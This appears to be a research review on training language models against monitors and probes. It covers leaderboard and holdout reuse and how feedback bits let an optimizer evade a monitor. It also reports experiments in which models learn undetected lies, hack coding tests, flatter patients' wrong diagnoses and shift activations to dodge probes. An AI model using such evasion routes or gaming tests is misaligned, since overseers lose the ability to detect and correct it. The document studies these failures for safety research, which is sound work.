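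*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a participant can lower the error rate on a plain leaderboard using only random guesses. The participant submits $k$ lists of random guesses on a yes-or-no task, then takes a majority vote of the lists that scored better than 50%. If the leaderboard uses $n$ labels, the combined list's posted error falls below 50% by an amount that grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, although the list is no better than chance on new data. A normal approximation puts the posted error at about 39% after 1,000 submissions against 4,000 labels. Rounding the scores a little doesn't prevent this, because the result holds even if every posted score is off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.016 for 4,000 labels.

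The Ladder mechanism restricts when the leaderboard releases a new score. It stores the participant's best posted error rate and a step size $\eta$. If a new submission's error rate is lower than the stored rate by more than $\eta$, the mechanism posts the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it posts the old rate again, and the participant learns only that the submission did not improve enough. The threshold falls each time a new rate is posted, so the participant can still compare new submissions with earlier ones, but the number of possible improvements is limited.

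With a suitable $\eta$, the posted rate stays within

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

of the true error rate of the best submission so far, with high probability and whatever strategy the participant follows. The number of submissions enters only through a logarithm, while the error of the plain leaderboard grows with $\sqrt{k}$. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can achieve an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

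Their proof works by counting bits. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so a complete record of the exchange needs only the time of each drop and the new rate. After $t$ submissions this takes at most $(1/\eta + 2)\log_2(4t/\eta)$ bits. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $t = 1{,}000$ that is 184 bits, while 1,000 scores with five decimals could carry 16,600. A record of $B$ bits can lead to at most $2^B$ different submissions. For each submission, the chance that its test error differs from its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. If $n$ is large enough, the sum of these chances is tiny, so the participant almost certainly never reaches a submission with a misleading score.

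The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. At the settings above, about 6,500 labels are needed to ensure with 95% confidence that the posted rate is within 0.2 of the truth. Blum and Hardt's practical version does better than the guarantee suggests. It sets the step from the data, requiring an improvement of about one standard error. In simulations with 4,000 labels, it showed only a small bias when attacked with a version of the random-guess strategy adapted to it. They also applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test shows that the restriction did little harm, but not how much it protects against overfitting.

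The protection also depends on how many accounts a participant has. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) treats a more general case, in which an analyst develops ideas on a training set and checks them on a separate holdout set. Analysts usually compute the result on the holdout set and look at it as often as they like.

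They tested this practice on data with no pattern. There were 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. Its measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%. Because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the attributes, it could no longer provide a fair test of them.

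Their alternative, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. For each quantity the analyst wants to check, it compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If the gap is below a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst already had, so the analyst learns only that the two averages are close. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average with added noise and deducts one from a budget $B$. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering. In the experiment, Thresholdout reported accuracies close to the true 50%. In a second experiment with 20 weakly informative attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier.

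To answer $m$ queries within a tolerance $\tau$, except with probability $\beta$, Thresholdout needs a holdout set with a size of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B \ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}.$$

The first factor is what $m$ queries would need if the analyst had fixed them all in advance. The second is the increase due to adaptivity, and it depends almost entirely on how often the training result is wrong. The experiments used less noise and a smaller threshold than the proof requires, so their success doesn't follow from the theorem.

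A simpler procedure from the same paper, SparseValidate, is closer to a monitor that only raises flags. The analyst submits any yes-or-no test of the holdout set and gets the answer, where "yes" means that validation failed. The procedure allows up to $m$ tests and $B$ failures. With 1,000 tests and at most 10 failures, there are about $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ possible sequences of answers, or 78 bits. For a holdout set of 10,000 examples, the chance that a proportion fixed in advance is off by 0.06 or more is at most $1.1 \times 10^{-31}$. Multiplying this by the number of sequences shows that, for a proportion the analyst chooses after seeing the answers, the chance of an error that large is at most about 3 in 100 million. If half the tests could fail, the same calculation would give no guarantee.

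Some restriction of this kind seems unavoidable. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues report in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that adding independent noise to every answer reduces the data needed to answer $m$ queries from an amount proportional to $m$ to roughly $\sqrt{m}$. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ arbitrary adaptive queries using $n$ data points. The Ladder and Thresholdout avoid this limit by not giving most queries a fresh answer.

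### When withholding the score protects

The counting argument also applies to monitors for misconduct. Suppose an optimizer does not know the details of a monitor, and any attempt chosen in advance has at most a chance $\beta$ of getting past it. Then $k$ bits of feedback can raise that chance to at most $2^k\beta$. For a holdout set, $\beta$ shrinks exponentially as the set grows, so a large set can give a good deal of feedback before the bound becomes useless. A monitor for misconduct can usually give far less. If an attempt chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 20 bits raise the bound above 1, where it no longer guarantees anything. The probe that Wong and colleagues tested missed about half the cheats at its middle setting, and withholding its score would not help catch those. More data reduces the sampling error that makes a holdout set misleading, but a monitor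 can have the same blind spot in every case it examines.

When a monitor catches most blind attempts, hiding its score can help if its weights are also secret. A close copy reveals nearly as much as the weights, so a monitor that a developer builds from a public model and public examples may be less secret than it appears. Defences that rely on hiding the gradient have often failed.

Limits on queries matter as much as secrecy. If the developer closes an account at its first flag, 1,000 queries have only 1,001 possible outcomes, because the first flag comes on one of them or not at all, so they reveal at most 10 bits. But at a false positive rate of 1%, an honest user would lose the account after 100 queries on average. Penalizing users only after several flags is fairer to honest users but reveals more, and a person who can open new accounts can avoid much of the limit under either rule.

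Training meets few of these conditions. A training algorithm may submit hundreds of thousands of answers, and the only consequence of a flag is a penalty that the algorithm learns from. Developers can keep some monitors out of training, so that the optimizer gets no feedback from them. If a monitor is used in training, showing only a flag instead of the score hides little over a long run, and the choice between the two matters mainly because of the slope each gives the training algorithm.

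## Training through a monitor and training on its verdicts

A developer who uses a probe in training has to choose how to use its score. The developer can add the score to the loss, where the trainer differentiates it, or use it as a reward, with one number for each answer the model writes. The developer can also use the score to label a dataset in advance by deciding which of two answers counts as better. These methods give the optimizer different information and make different changes to the model easier.

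### What each route makes cheap

A linear probe computes $z = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the activation at some token and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights and offset. The derivative of $z$ with respect to $h$ is $w$, so putting the score into the loss gives the optimizer the direction that lowers the score fastest. To lower the score by $\Delta$, an activation only has to move $\Delta/\|w\|$ along that direction, and it can stay unchanged in thousands of other directions. A model can do this for every text at once by adding roughly the same vector to all its activations. The text is fixed while the trainer computes this gradient, so the gradient doesn't directly reward the model for choosing better words.

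When the probe supplies a reward, the policy gradient does not use the probe's derivative. All the answers in a group come from the same weights, so their scores differ only because their texts differ. A shift in activations that lowered every score equally would not create a difference in reward between them. The easiest changes are in wording, and they start from variants the model already produces occasionally, such as a cheat without its incriminating comment. Activations can still drift as a side effect, as they did in Wong and colleagues' runs.

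With labels, the probe's work is over before training begins. The usual method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. This makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The probe appears nowhere in the formula. Moving activations or inventing a new disguise earns nothing, because nobody scores the model again. The model learns whatever sets chosen answers apart from rejected ones across the dataset, including any consistent mistakes the probe made.

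### Ranked answers and a differentiated penalty

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, in two ways: on labels from probes, and with a penalty differentiated through the probes. They fitted each probe on 500 of the model's replies to toxic online comments, using a separate text classifier to decide which replies were toxic.

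For the labels, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the chosen answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected one. A comparison run ranked the replies with the text classifier instead. For the penalty, the model was trained to predict 10,000 toxic comments, with the probe's estimated probability of toxicity added to the loss and the gradient flowing through the frozen probe.

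Afterwards they measured how well probes still worked, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested the probes used in training, others they had held out, and new ones fitted to the trained model. Before training, 22–23% of replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
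|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier ranks | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe ranks | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes rank | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Toxicity stayed easier to detect when probes ranked the replies than when the text classifier did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features that separate chosen from rejected replies. But this should also apply to the classifier, because the optimizer receives only pairs of texts in either case, and the classifier's pairs differ in toxicity too. The classifier-trained model was also the least toxic, so the difference may have arisen because it produced fewer toxic replies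 for fitting and testing a probe. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single random seed and describe the results as noisy. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 15% is four replies.

The penalty did little to limit toxicity, which rose from 22% to 35% with it and to 38% without it. In a separate test with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz raised the penalty's weight as high as 1,000, and toxicity still ended between 32% and 42%. This is less surprising given that the model was learning to predict toxic comments while the penalty lowered the probe's score on those same comments. The model could satisfy the penalty only by representing toxic text as less toxic, not by writing something politer. The AUC of the single training probe fell to 0.942, while retrained probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that scores fell overall but stayed in much the same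 order, so a lower threshold would restore most of the accuracy.

The two halves of the experiment differ in data and purpose as well as in how they use the probe. The DPO runs were meant to make a model less toxic using its own replies, while the supervised runs were meant to limit the damage from toxic training data. The results are therefore consistent with the idea that differentiating through a probe encourages evasion and ranking with it does not, but they can't separate the effect of how the probe was used from the effects of the other differences.

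### Lie detectors as labellers

Labels can also lead to evasion, particularly if the optimizer can test new answers against them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied labellers who prefer a lie as long as they don't recognize it. Their dataset has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one prompt, an app's internal log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children. A finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no.

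The lie detector was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a threshold set for a chosen false positive rate. Simulated labellers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a flagged lie at −1, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The detector affected training only through these labels. Cundy and Gleave trained some models directly on the labels with DPO. For others, they fitted a reward model to the labels and ran GRPO against it with a KL penalty.

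Recall made the largest difference under GRPO. The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. The change was abrupt, and nearly every model lied more than 85% of the time when recall was below roughly 70–75%. Under DPO, lying increased gradually as recall fell and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

Those rewards alone would not make indiscriminate lying pay at a recall of 70%. At recall $R$, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

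$$2(1-R) - R = 2 - 3R,$$

which beats the 1 for telling the truth only if $R$ is below one third. The GRPO models lied at much higher recall because they had learned which lies get through. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference from DPO to exploration. GRPO can compare the model's own answers to the same prompt, while DPO gets one fixed pair and has to guess what made the difference.

The detector supplied only flags, but the reward model fitted to those flags had a continuous output, so GRPO optimized a smooth, learned approximation of a thresholded verdict. Cundy and Gleave think the models trained with a detector recall of about 91% stayed honest because the reward model had not learned from the few undetected lies in its data. When they gave GRPO a more accurate reward model, deception generally rose at the same recall. A more accurate reward model can therefore make a mediocre detector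 less safe to train on.

The KL penalty mattered most when recall was mediocre. At about 70% recall, around nine answers in ten were undetected lies when the penalty's weight $\beta$ was below 0.05. Lying fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. At $\beta = 0.001$, the lies had converged on a template that began with a note about caution, then "Initial reports suggest". The penalty helps only if the reference model is mostly honest.

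Almost all the successful lies scored below the detector threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A developer who had kept the scores could have caught many of these lies with a lower threshold, but would also have had more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend recall above 90%, training without exploration, strong regularization towards an honest model, and separate monitors that are not used for labelling. The exact cut-offs come from one dataset, with simulated labellers and initially honest models of at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models might produce better detectors, but they might also learn evasion from fewer examples.

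### Frozen and refitted probes

Backpropagating through a probe is a harder test than training on its verdicts, because it gives the optimizer the exact direction that evades the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes that the trainer keeps updating.

At each step the model writes answers, and one or more probes score the activation $h_t$ at each token $t$. With $K$ probes and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tokens, the loss is

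$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

A positive $z_k$ indicates harm or dishonesty. The hinge has its margin at a score of −1, and the KL term applies only to ordinary, benign requests.

For harmfulness, the team started with two models that comply with dangerous requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how much usable help an answer gives with a harmful request. With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models. The table gives the scores on 40 requests the team held out for testing.

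| Model | Before | One frozen probe | One refitted probe | 16 frozen probes | 16 refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The frozen probes failed in the way the geometry suggests. Activations for harmful and benign answers both moved in the direction $-w$, and the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary, but the two groups remained as distinct as before.

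Refitting the probe removes the benefit of shifting every activation by $-c\,w$. The shift lowers every score by $c\|w\|^2$, so a frozen probe stops firing, but a refitted probe raises its offset $b$ by the same amount, which restores the old scores. After each model update, the team trained the probes further on the same 1,500 labelled answers, using the current model's activations. To lower the loss for long, the model has to make its own answers resemble the benign examples more than the harmful ones, or make the two kinds of example harder to tell apart.

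The shape of the penalty mattered much less than the refitting. The team also tried cross-entropy, which has a slope everywhere and so keeps pushing after the hinge has stopped, but safety and usefulness came out nearly the same. They suggest that the extra push was too weak. Cross-entropy's slope supports this explanation, since it falls from 0.27 at a score of −1 to 0.007 at −5.

To improve honesty, the team trained Qwen3-14B against refitted probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear probes. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained one disputed the premise. The team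 used the same 100 prompts to choose the best of up to 30 checkpoints, which inflates the scores. With a standard error near 0.05, this might add about 0.1, so it can't explain the whole gain.

The harmfulness results look less good when you read the answers. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other answers only appeared to comply, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were broken text. One reply to a request for fake reviews was an introductory line followed by the numbers from 1 to at least 61. Broken text scores as harmless, so part of the improvement came from the model failing to answer. The honesty runs did not have this problem.

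The safety training was also easy to remove. After further training on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama model trained against 16 refitted probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, stayed at about 0.12 after the same training.

### Does training spoil a differentiable monitor?

The 2026 study contradicts the claim that training through a monitor always spoils it, at least if "spoil" means making the property undetectable. New linear probes for harmfulness had an AUC of 0.88–0.89 before training and 0.85–0.90 after it. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.99 before and 0.98–0.99 after. New harmfulness probes did about as well when the model had been trained against frozen probes. In those runs, the optimizer had got past the frozen probe's threshold without removing the information the probe had used.

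A threshold can fail even when no probe takes part in training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) follows a frozen probe during reinforcement learning with rewards from a program that checks answers. The probe reads whether the answer to a problem is derivable, and a score above zero means that it is. In ten runs, the average score for problems without a derivable answer ended between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the threshold. Problems with a derivable answer averaged +22 to +27, and the probe's AUC was still 0.92–0.99. Someone with access to the scores could move the threshold, but for someone who received only flags, the monitor would have stopped working.

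The evidence behind the reassuring figures is limited. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests its new probes mainly on answers from a public dataset. These tests show that the trained model still distinguishes harmful from benign text, but not that a probe would catch the model's own misbehaviour, which the model might represent differently. Training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

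Refitting also complicates the measurement. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a refitted probe gives a different result, the model's representation or the probe itself may have changed. In one comparison, a frozen and a refitted probe both scored 1.000 on one set of trials, but on another set one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The paper adds that a frozen probe is not automatically the better measure. The Zurich and Tübingen team found that their refitted probes rotated by up to 90 degrees and took this as a sign that the representation was changing. But Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to different samples from a single unchanged model and found an average angle of about 75 degrees between them, so a large rotation is weak evidence that the model has changed.

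### The dispute over training on internals

The argument against using such tools in training is older than most of these experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model reached it or on the tools that reveal this, because developers need those tools to find out when the model misbehaves.

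Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both and agrees with them about language models. Byrnes allows an exception for tools so good that a model couldn't hide bad thoughts from them, but thinks such tools are unlikely. Another exception is a system in which the reward changes what the model wants without directly changing the beliefs that the tool reads, so no gradient pushes those beliefs to become unreadable. Byrnes later added that a policy gradient could still reinforce an undetected deception that occurred by chance, or move the model towards one in small steps.

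*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* also gives an evolutionary version of the argument. Training on interpretability removes the bad behaviours that the tools catch, while training for capability keeps producing new ones. Over many rounds, the behaviours that the tools miss are the ones that survive. The effect therefore depends on the length of training, and a run of 50 steps provides little evidence about it.

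Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that this research should not be taboo. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, notes that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but never for internals. It may also be possible to check some things only in the internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched.

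Nanda's strongest argument is that gradient descent tends to take the easiest path. A probe has to be very robust if a model can do well only by breaking it, but if the model can also do well by behaving well, breaking the probe only has to be harder than that. This helps explain the experiments. In Cundy and Gleave's, an undetected lie was rewarded twice as much as the truth, so evasion was well rewarded. In the Zurich and Tübingen runs nothing rewarded harmful answers, yet the model still evaded frozen probes, because shifting its activations was easier than changing its behaviour. Refitting the probes made that shift useless. Nobody has shown that refitting would work as well when misbehaviour is strongly rewarded.

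Bronson Schoen gave the best reply to Nanda in the comments. He argues that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internals. After training on the internals, a lack of visible misbehaviour may only mean that the internals have become misleading, and there is nothing deeper to check. Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful method is safe until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, and that training against one kind of probe might leave others working. The retrained probes in the toxicity and harmfulness experiments give this some support, although they were similar to the probes used in training.

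The commenters also disagreed about whether backpropagating through a probe or using it as a reward does more damage. Nanda is less worried about the reward, since the model then gets no gradient through the probe. Another commenter guessed that reinforcement learning is worse, because backpropagation breaks only the probe used in training, while a reward teaches evasion that also works on other probes. The frozen-probe results are consistent with that account of backpropagation, but they include no reinforcement learning, so they can't settle the comparison.

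Nanda worries about refitted probes because repeated refitting pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe, whereas freezing a probe leaves the developer free to train another one afterwards. The evidence so far is mostly against this. In the Zurich and Tübingen runs, harmfulness became harder for new probes to read only in some later layers, and only when the team had refitted from scratch after every step. But Nanda's prediction is about what eventually happens, and the frozen probes that Nanda considers safer for monitoring left most of the harmful behaviour in place.

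*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes using some monitors in training and keeping others for evaluation. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) A held-out monitor adds little if it has the same blind spots as the training monitors, so its value depends on how much their failures overlap.

The essay includes an example from Matt MacDermott that shows why the held-out monitors are valuable. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains against the test and it is easy to get round, the share of aligned models stays near 10%. If the developer trains without it and discards every model that fails, the share among those that pass is

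$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

Only 18% of models pass, so each accepted model takes five or six training runs on average. That would be very expensive for a large model.

Byrnes, whom the essay quotes, objects that when models keep learning after release, strong optimization against a fixed judge will find a way round it, while weak optimization may fail to pull the model back as it drifts. In response, the essay tentatively proposes combining several different monitors and responding to detected misbehaviour by teaching better principles instead of only penalizing it. *Should you train against the monitor?* answers its title question "35% yes" if a developer can deploy only one model, and says the answer depends on how much safety comes from the model's alignment and how much from being able to monitor it.

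*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reports that in July the interpretability company Goodfire announced a private test of a training platform, along with a demonstration that uses probes as rewards. The post rejects a blanket ban on such training and argues that the real danger is training on every reliable monitoring method until none is left.

That danger has grown since February, when Nanda wrote that it was not yet settled whether interpretability is useful for auditing models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic now needs interpretability for current safety work. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If written reasoning reveals less, developers risk more by training on every probe they trust.

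## Graded penalties, thresholded penalties and discarded samples compared

Most experiments with monitors in training use only one kind of penalty, so comparisons between graded and thresholded penalties usually also involve different models, tasks and probes. Wong and colleagues used the same probe on the same model to compare a graded penalty, a thresholded penalty and screening, which drops flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them.

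The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and without written reasoning. Each step used 16 answers to each of 16 prompts. Every condition had ten runs with different random seeds, which also changed the order of the training data. The researchers counted a run as hacked if answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if fewer than about 6% of answers were correct, which is less than half the original model's rate. They call the second outcome degeneration and treat it as another way of evading the monitor.

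Two other tasks accompany the coding task, in which the model can replace the tests. In the medical task, a patient's question ends with a suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer receives a reward of 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's reply and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The model learns to agree with patients even though a correct answer receives twice the reward. In the biography task, the reward combines the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, the number of claims and a quality score from a language model. Doubling the weight on the number of claims creates the loophole. Without a monitor, the model learned to pad its biographies with invented dates and awards, and the share of supported claims fell from 23% to 11%.

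### One probe, three uses

In the coding task, the standard graded penalty is 3.0 times the probe's score, so a score of 0.6 subtracts 1.8 points from the reward. The standard thresholded penalty is 3.0 for any score above the cut-off, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. Under screening, GRPO computes the group's mean and standard deviation without the flagged answers, and the policy gradient makes those answers neither more nor less likely. Because the judge's cut-off was far below the middle of its scale, its graded penalty was rescaled so that an answer at the cut-off receives half the maximum penalty.

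They also set the penalty's weight to half, one or two times the correctness reward, and the probe's threshold to 0.85, 0.48 or 0.29.

To put all these variations on one scale, they defined monitor reward dominance, the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps:

$$D = \underset{t_0 \to t_{20}}{\mathrm{avg}} \; \frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}.$$

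Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is the reward for code that compiles and $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the reward for passing the tests. The model hardly hacks in the first 20 steps, so $D$ mostly measures how heavily the monitor penalizes ordinary answers.

### More signal, less hacking, more drift

Higher dominance was associated with less hacking (correlation −0.65). Penalties with a low weight or low recall did not reduce hacking. The model could hack without first evading these monitors, because hacking yielded enough reward even with an occasional penalty.

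Higher dominance also went with more representation drift, the fall in probe scores that comes from changed activations rather than changed text. The group records drift as a negative number, so its correlation with dominance was negative, at −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift. This figure is not fully comparable with the −0.65 for hacking rate, because a hacking rate describes a whole set of ten runs, while drift differs from run to run, and averaging over seeds removes noise that would weaken a correlation. For judges, dominance stayed between 0 and 0.15, too narrow a range to analyse.

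A graded penalty at double weight did the most damage. Four of ten runs degenerated under it, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. This can happen because the penalty at double weight is 6.0 times the score, which can leave an honest but wrong answer with less reward than a stub that returns its input unchanged. An honest wrong answer with a score of 0.2 earns 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, while a stub with a score of 0.03 earns 0.32. If no answer to that problem passes the tests, the stub has the highest reward in the group and training reinforces it. Some of the degenerate runs produced such stubs, while others printed "Hello, world!" or filled the page with blank space. In runs that collapsed against a probe, average drift reached −0.62.

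Part of this danger comes from the slope itself and would remain with a smaller penalty. When every answer to a problem compiles but fails, the other rewards tie. If a thresholded monitor flags none of the answers, the tie remains and the group has no effect on training. A graded penalty breaks the tie, and after GRPO's rescaling, scores of 0.02 and 0.04 can move the model as much as scores of 0.2 and 0.4, whatever the weight of the penalty. Ties under a thresholded penalty therefore remove some learning signal, but they also prevent the model from being trained on meaningless differences in score.

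Thresholded penalties can also cause drift, even when the outputs look fine. In one run with the probe at its loosest setting, the model never started hacking, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of its answers, all incorrectly. Over 400 steps, the flags almost disappeared and drift reached −0.2. On known hacks, the probe's recall using the trained model's activations had fallen from 89% to 48%.

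### Why screening fails with perfect labels

Screening with the probe stopped drift completely but did not stop hacking. The model still found hacks whose wording the probe had scored too low from the start. Screening with a judge had no benefit.

The most surprising result was that hacking still took over in four of ten runs even when screening with the true labels removed every hack from the update. This happened because an answer is labeled a hack only if it replaces the tests and also fails the real ones. If the model replaces the tests but solves the problem, the answer counts as correct and stays in training with full reward.

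Suppose a group contains two honest failures with rewards of 0.5, a correct solution that also replaces the tests, with a reward of 3.5, and a hack. The two methods give these advantages:

| Answer | Thresholded penalty of 3.0 | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure (two answers) | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Correct, but replaces the tests | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Hack | −0.58 | none |

The penalty and screening both reinforce the correct solution, including its habit of replacing the tests. The penalty also discourages the hack, which shares that habit, while screening discards the hack without penalizing it. Under screening, replacing the tests can therefore spread through answers that the label allows, until the model does it on problems it can't solve. The monitor identified hacks perfectly but did not detect the habit that leads to them. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening with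 a low threshold, which also removes many of the answers that only attempt a hack, although it shrinks the batch and discards many honest answers.

### When hacking pays

The group also simulated monitors that could not be evaded, to separate the effect of a monitor's accuracy from that of its exploitable weaknesses. They flipped a random share of the true labels, so no change of wording could make a flag less likely. They then compared the average reward for hacking with that for honest work under a monitor that is right 90% of the time.

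A successful hack earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor flags it, so its average reward is

$$0.1 \times 3.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

When hacking begins to spread, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly. If the monitor wrongly penalizes 10% of all honest attempts, honest work earns

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3.0 - 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.25.$$

If the monitor's accuracy is $a$ instead of 0.9, hacking earns $3.5 - 3a$ and honest work earns $3a - 1.45$. The two are equal at $a = 0.825$, so a monitor with random errors has to be right about 83% of the time before honest work earns more than hacking. At 70% accuracy, hacking earns 1.4 and honest work earns 0.65.

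The same sum works for any monitor. Let $R$ be its recall, $F$ its false positive rate, $p$ the share of problems the model solves honestly, and $\lambda$ the penalty as a multiple of the correctness reward. Honest work pays better when

$$\lambda (R - F) > 1 - p.$$

With $p = 0.35$ and the standard weight, $R - F$ must exceed 0.65. The table applies this to monitors in the study, using the rates measured before training.

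| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | $R - F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Probe, threshold 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 |
| Probe, threshold 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| Probe, threshold 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Judge, GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 0.63 |

No threshold makes this probe accurate enough at the standard weight. Most runs with the ordinary probe penalty ended in hacking, but the model had a reason to hack even if it never learned to evade the probe. At half weight, $R - F$ would have to exceed 1.3, which is impossible, so even a perfect monitor would fail. At double weight, the requirement falls to about 0.33, and the probe meets it at its two looser settings, but graded penalties caused many runs to degenerate at that weight.

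The sum predicts individual runs less well. In November, the simulated monitors at 70% and 90% matched or beat the real probe and judge, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving coding ability. Because the 70% monitor and the probe at its middle threshold have almost the same $R - F$, this result supports the group's view that errors a model can't exploit do less harm. But the sum is hard to reconcile with an earlier benchmark by the same group, in which none of the three penalty runs with a 70% accurate monitor had more than 20% hacking after training, although hacking should have earned twice as much reward as honesty. One of the three runs at 90% exceeded 20% hacking, although honesty should have earned more reward.

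Timing may explain the first of these. The original model tried to replace the tests in fewer than one answer in a thousand, and random penalties on 30% of honest answers add a lot of noise. A reward that favours hacking on average may take more than 200 steps to have a visible effect.

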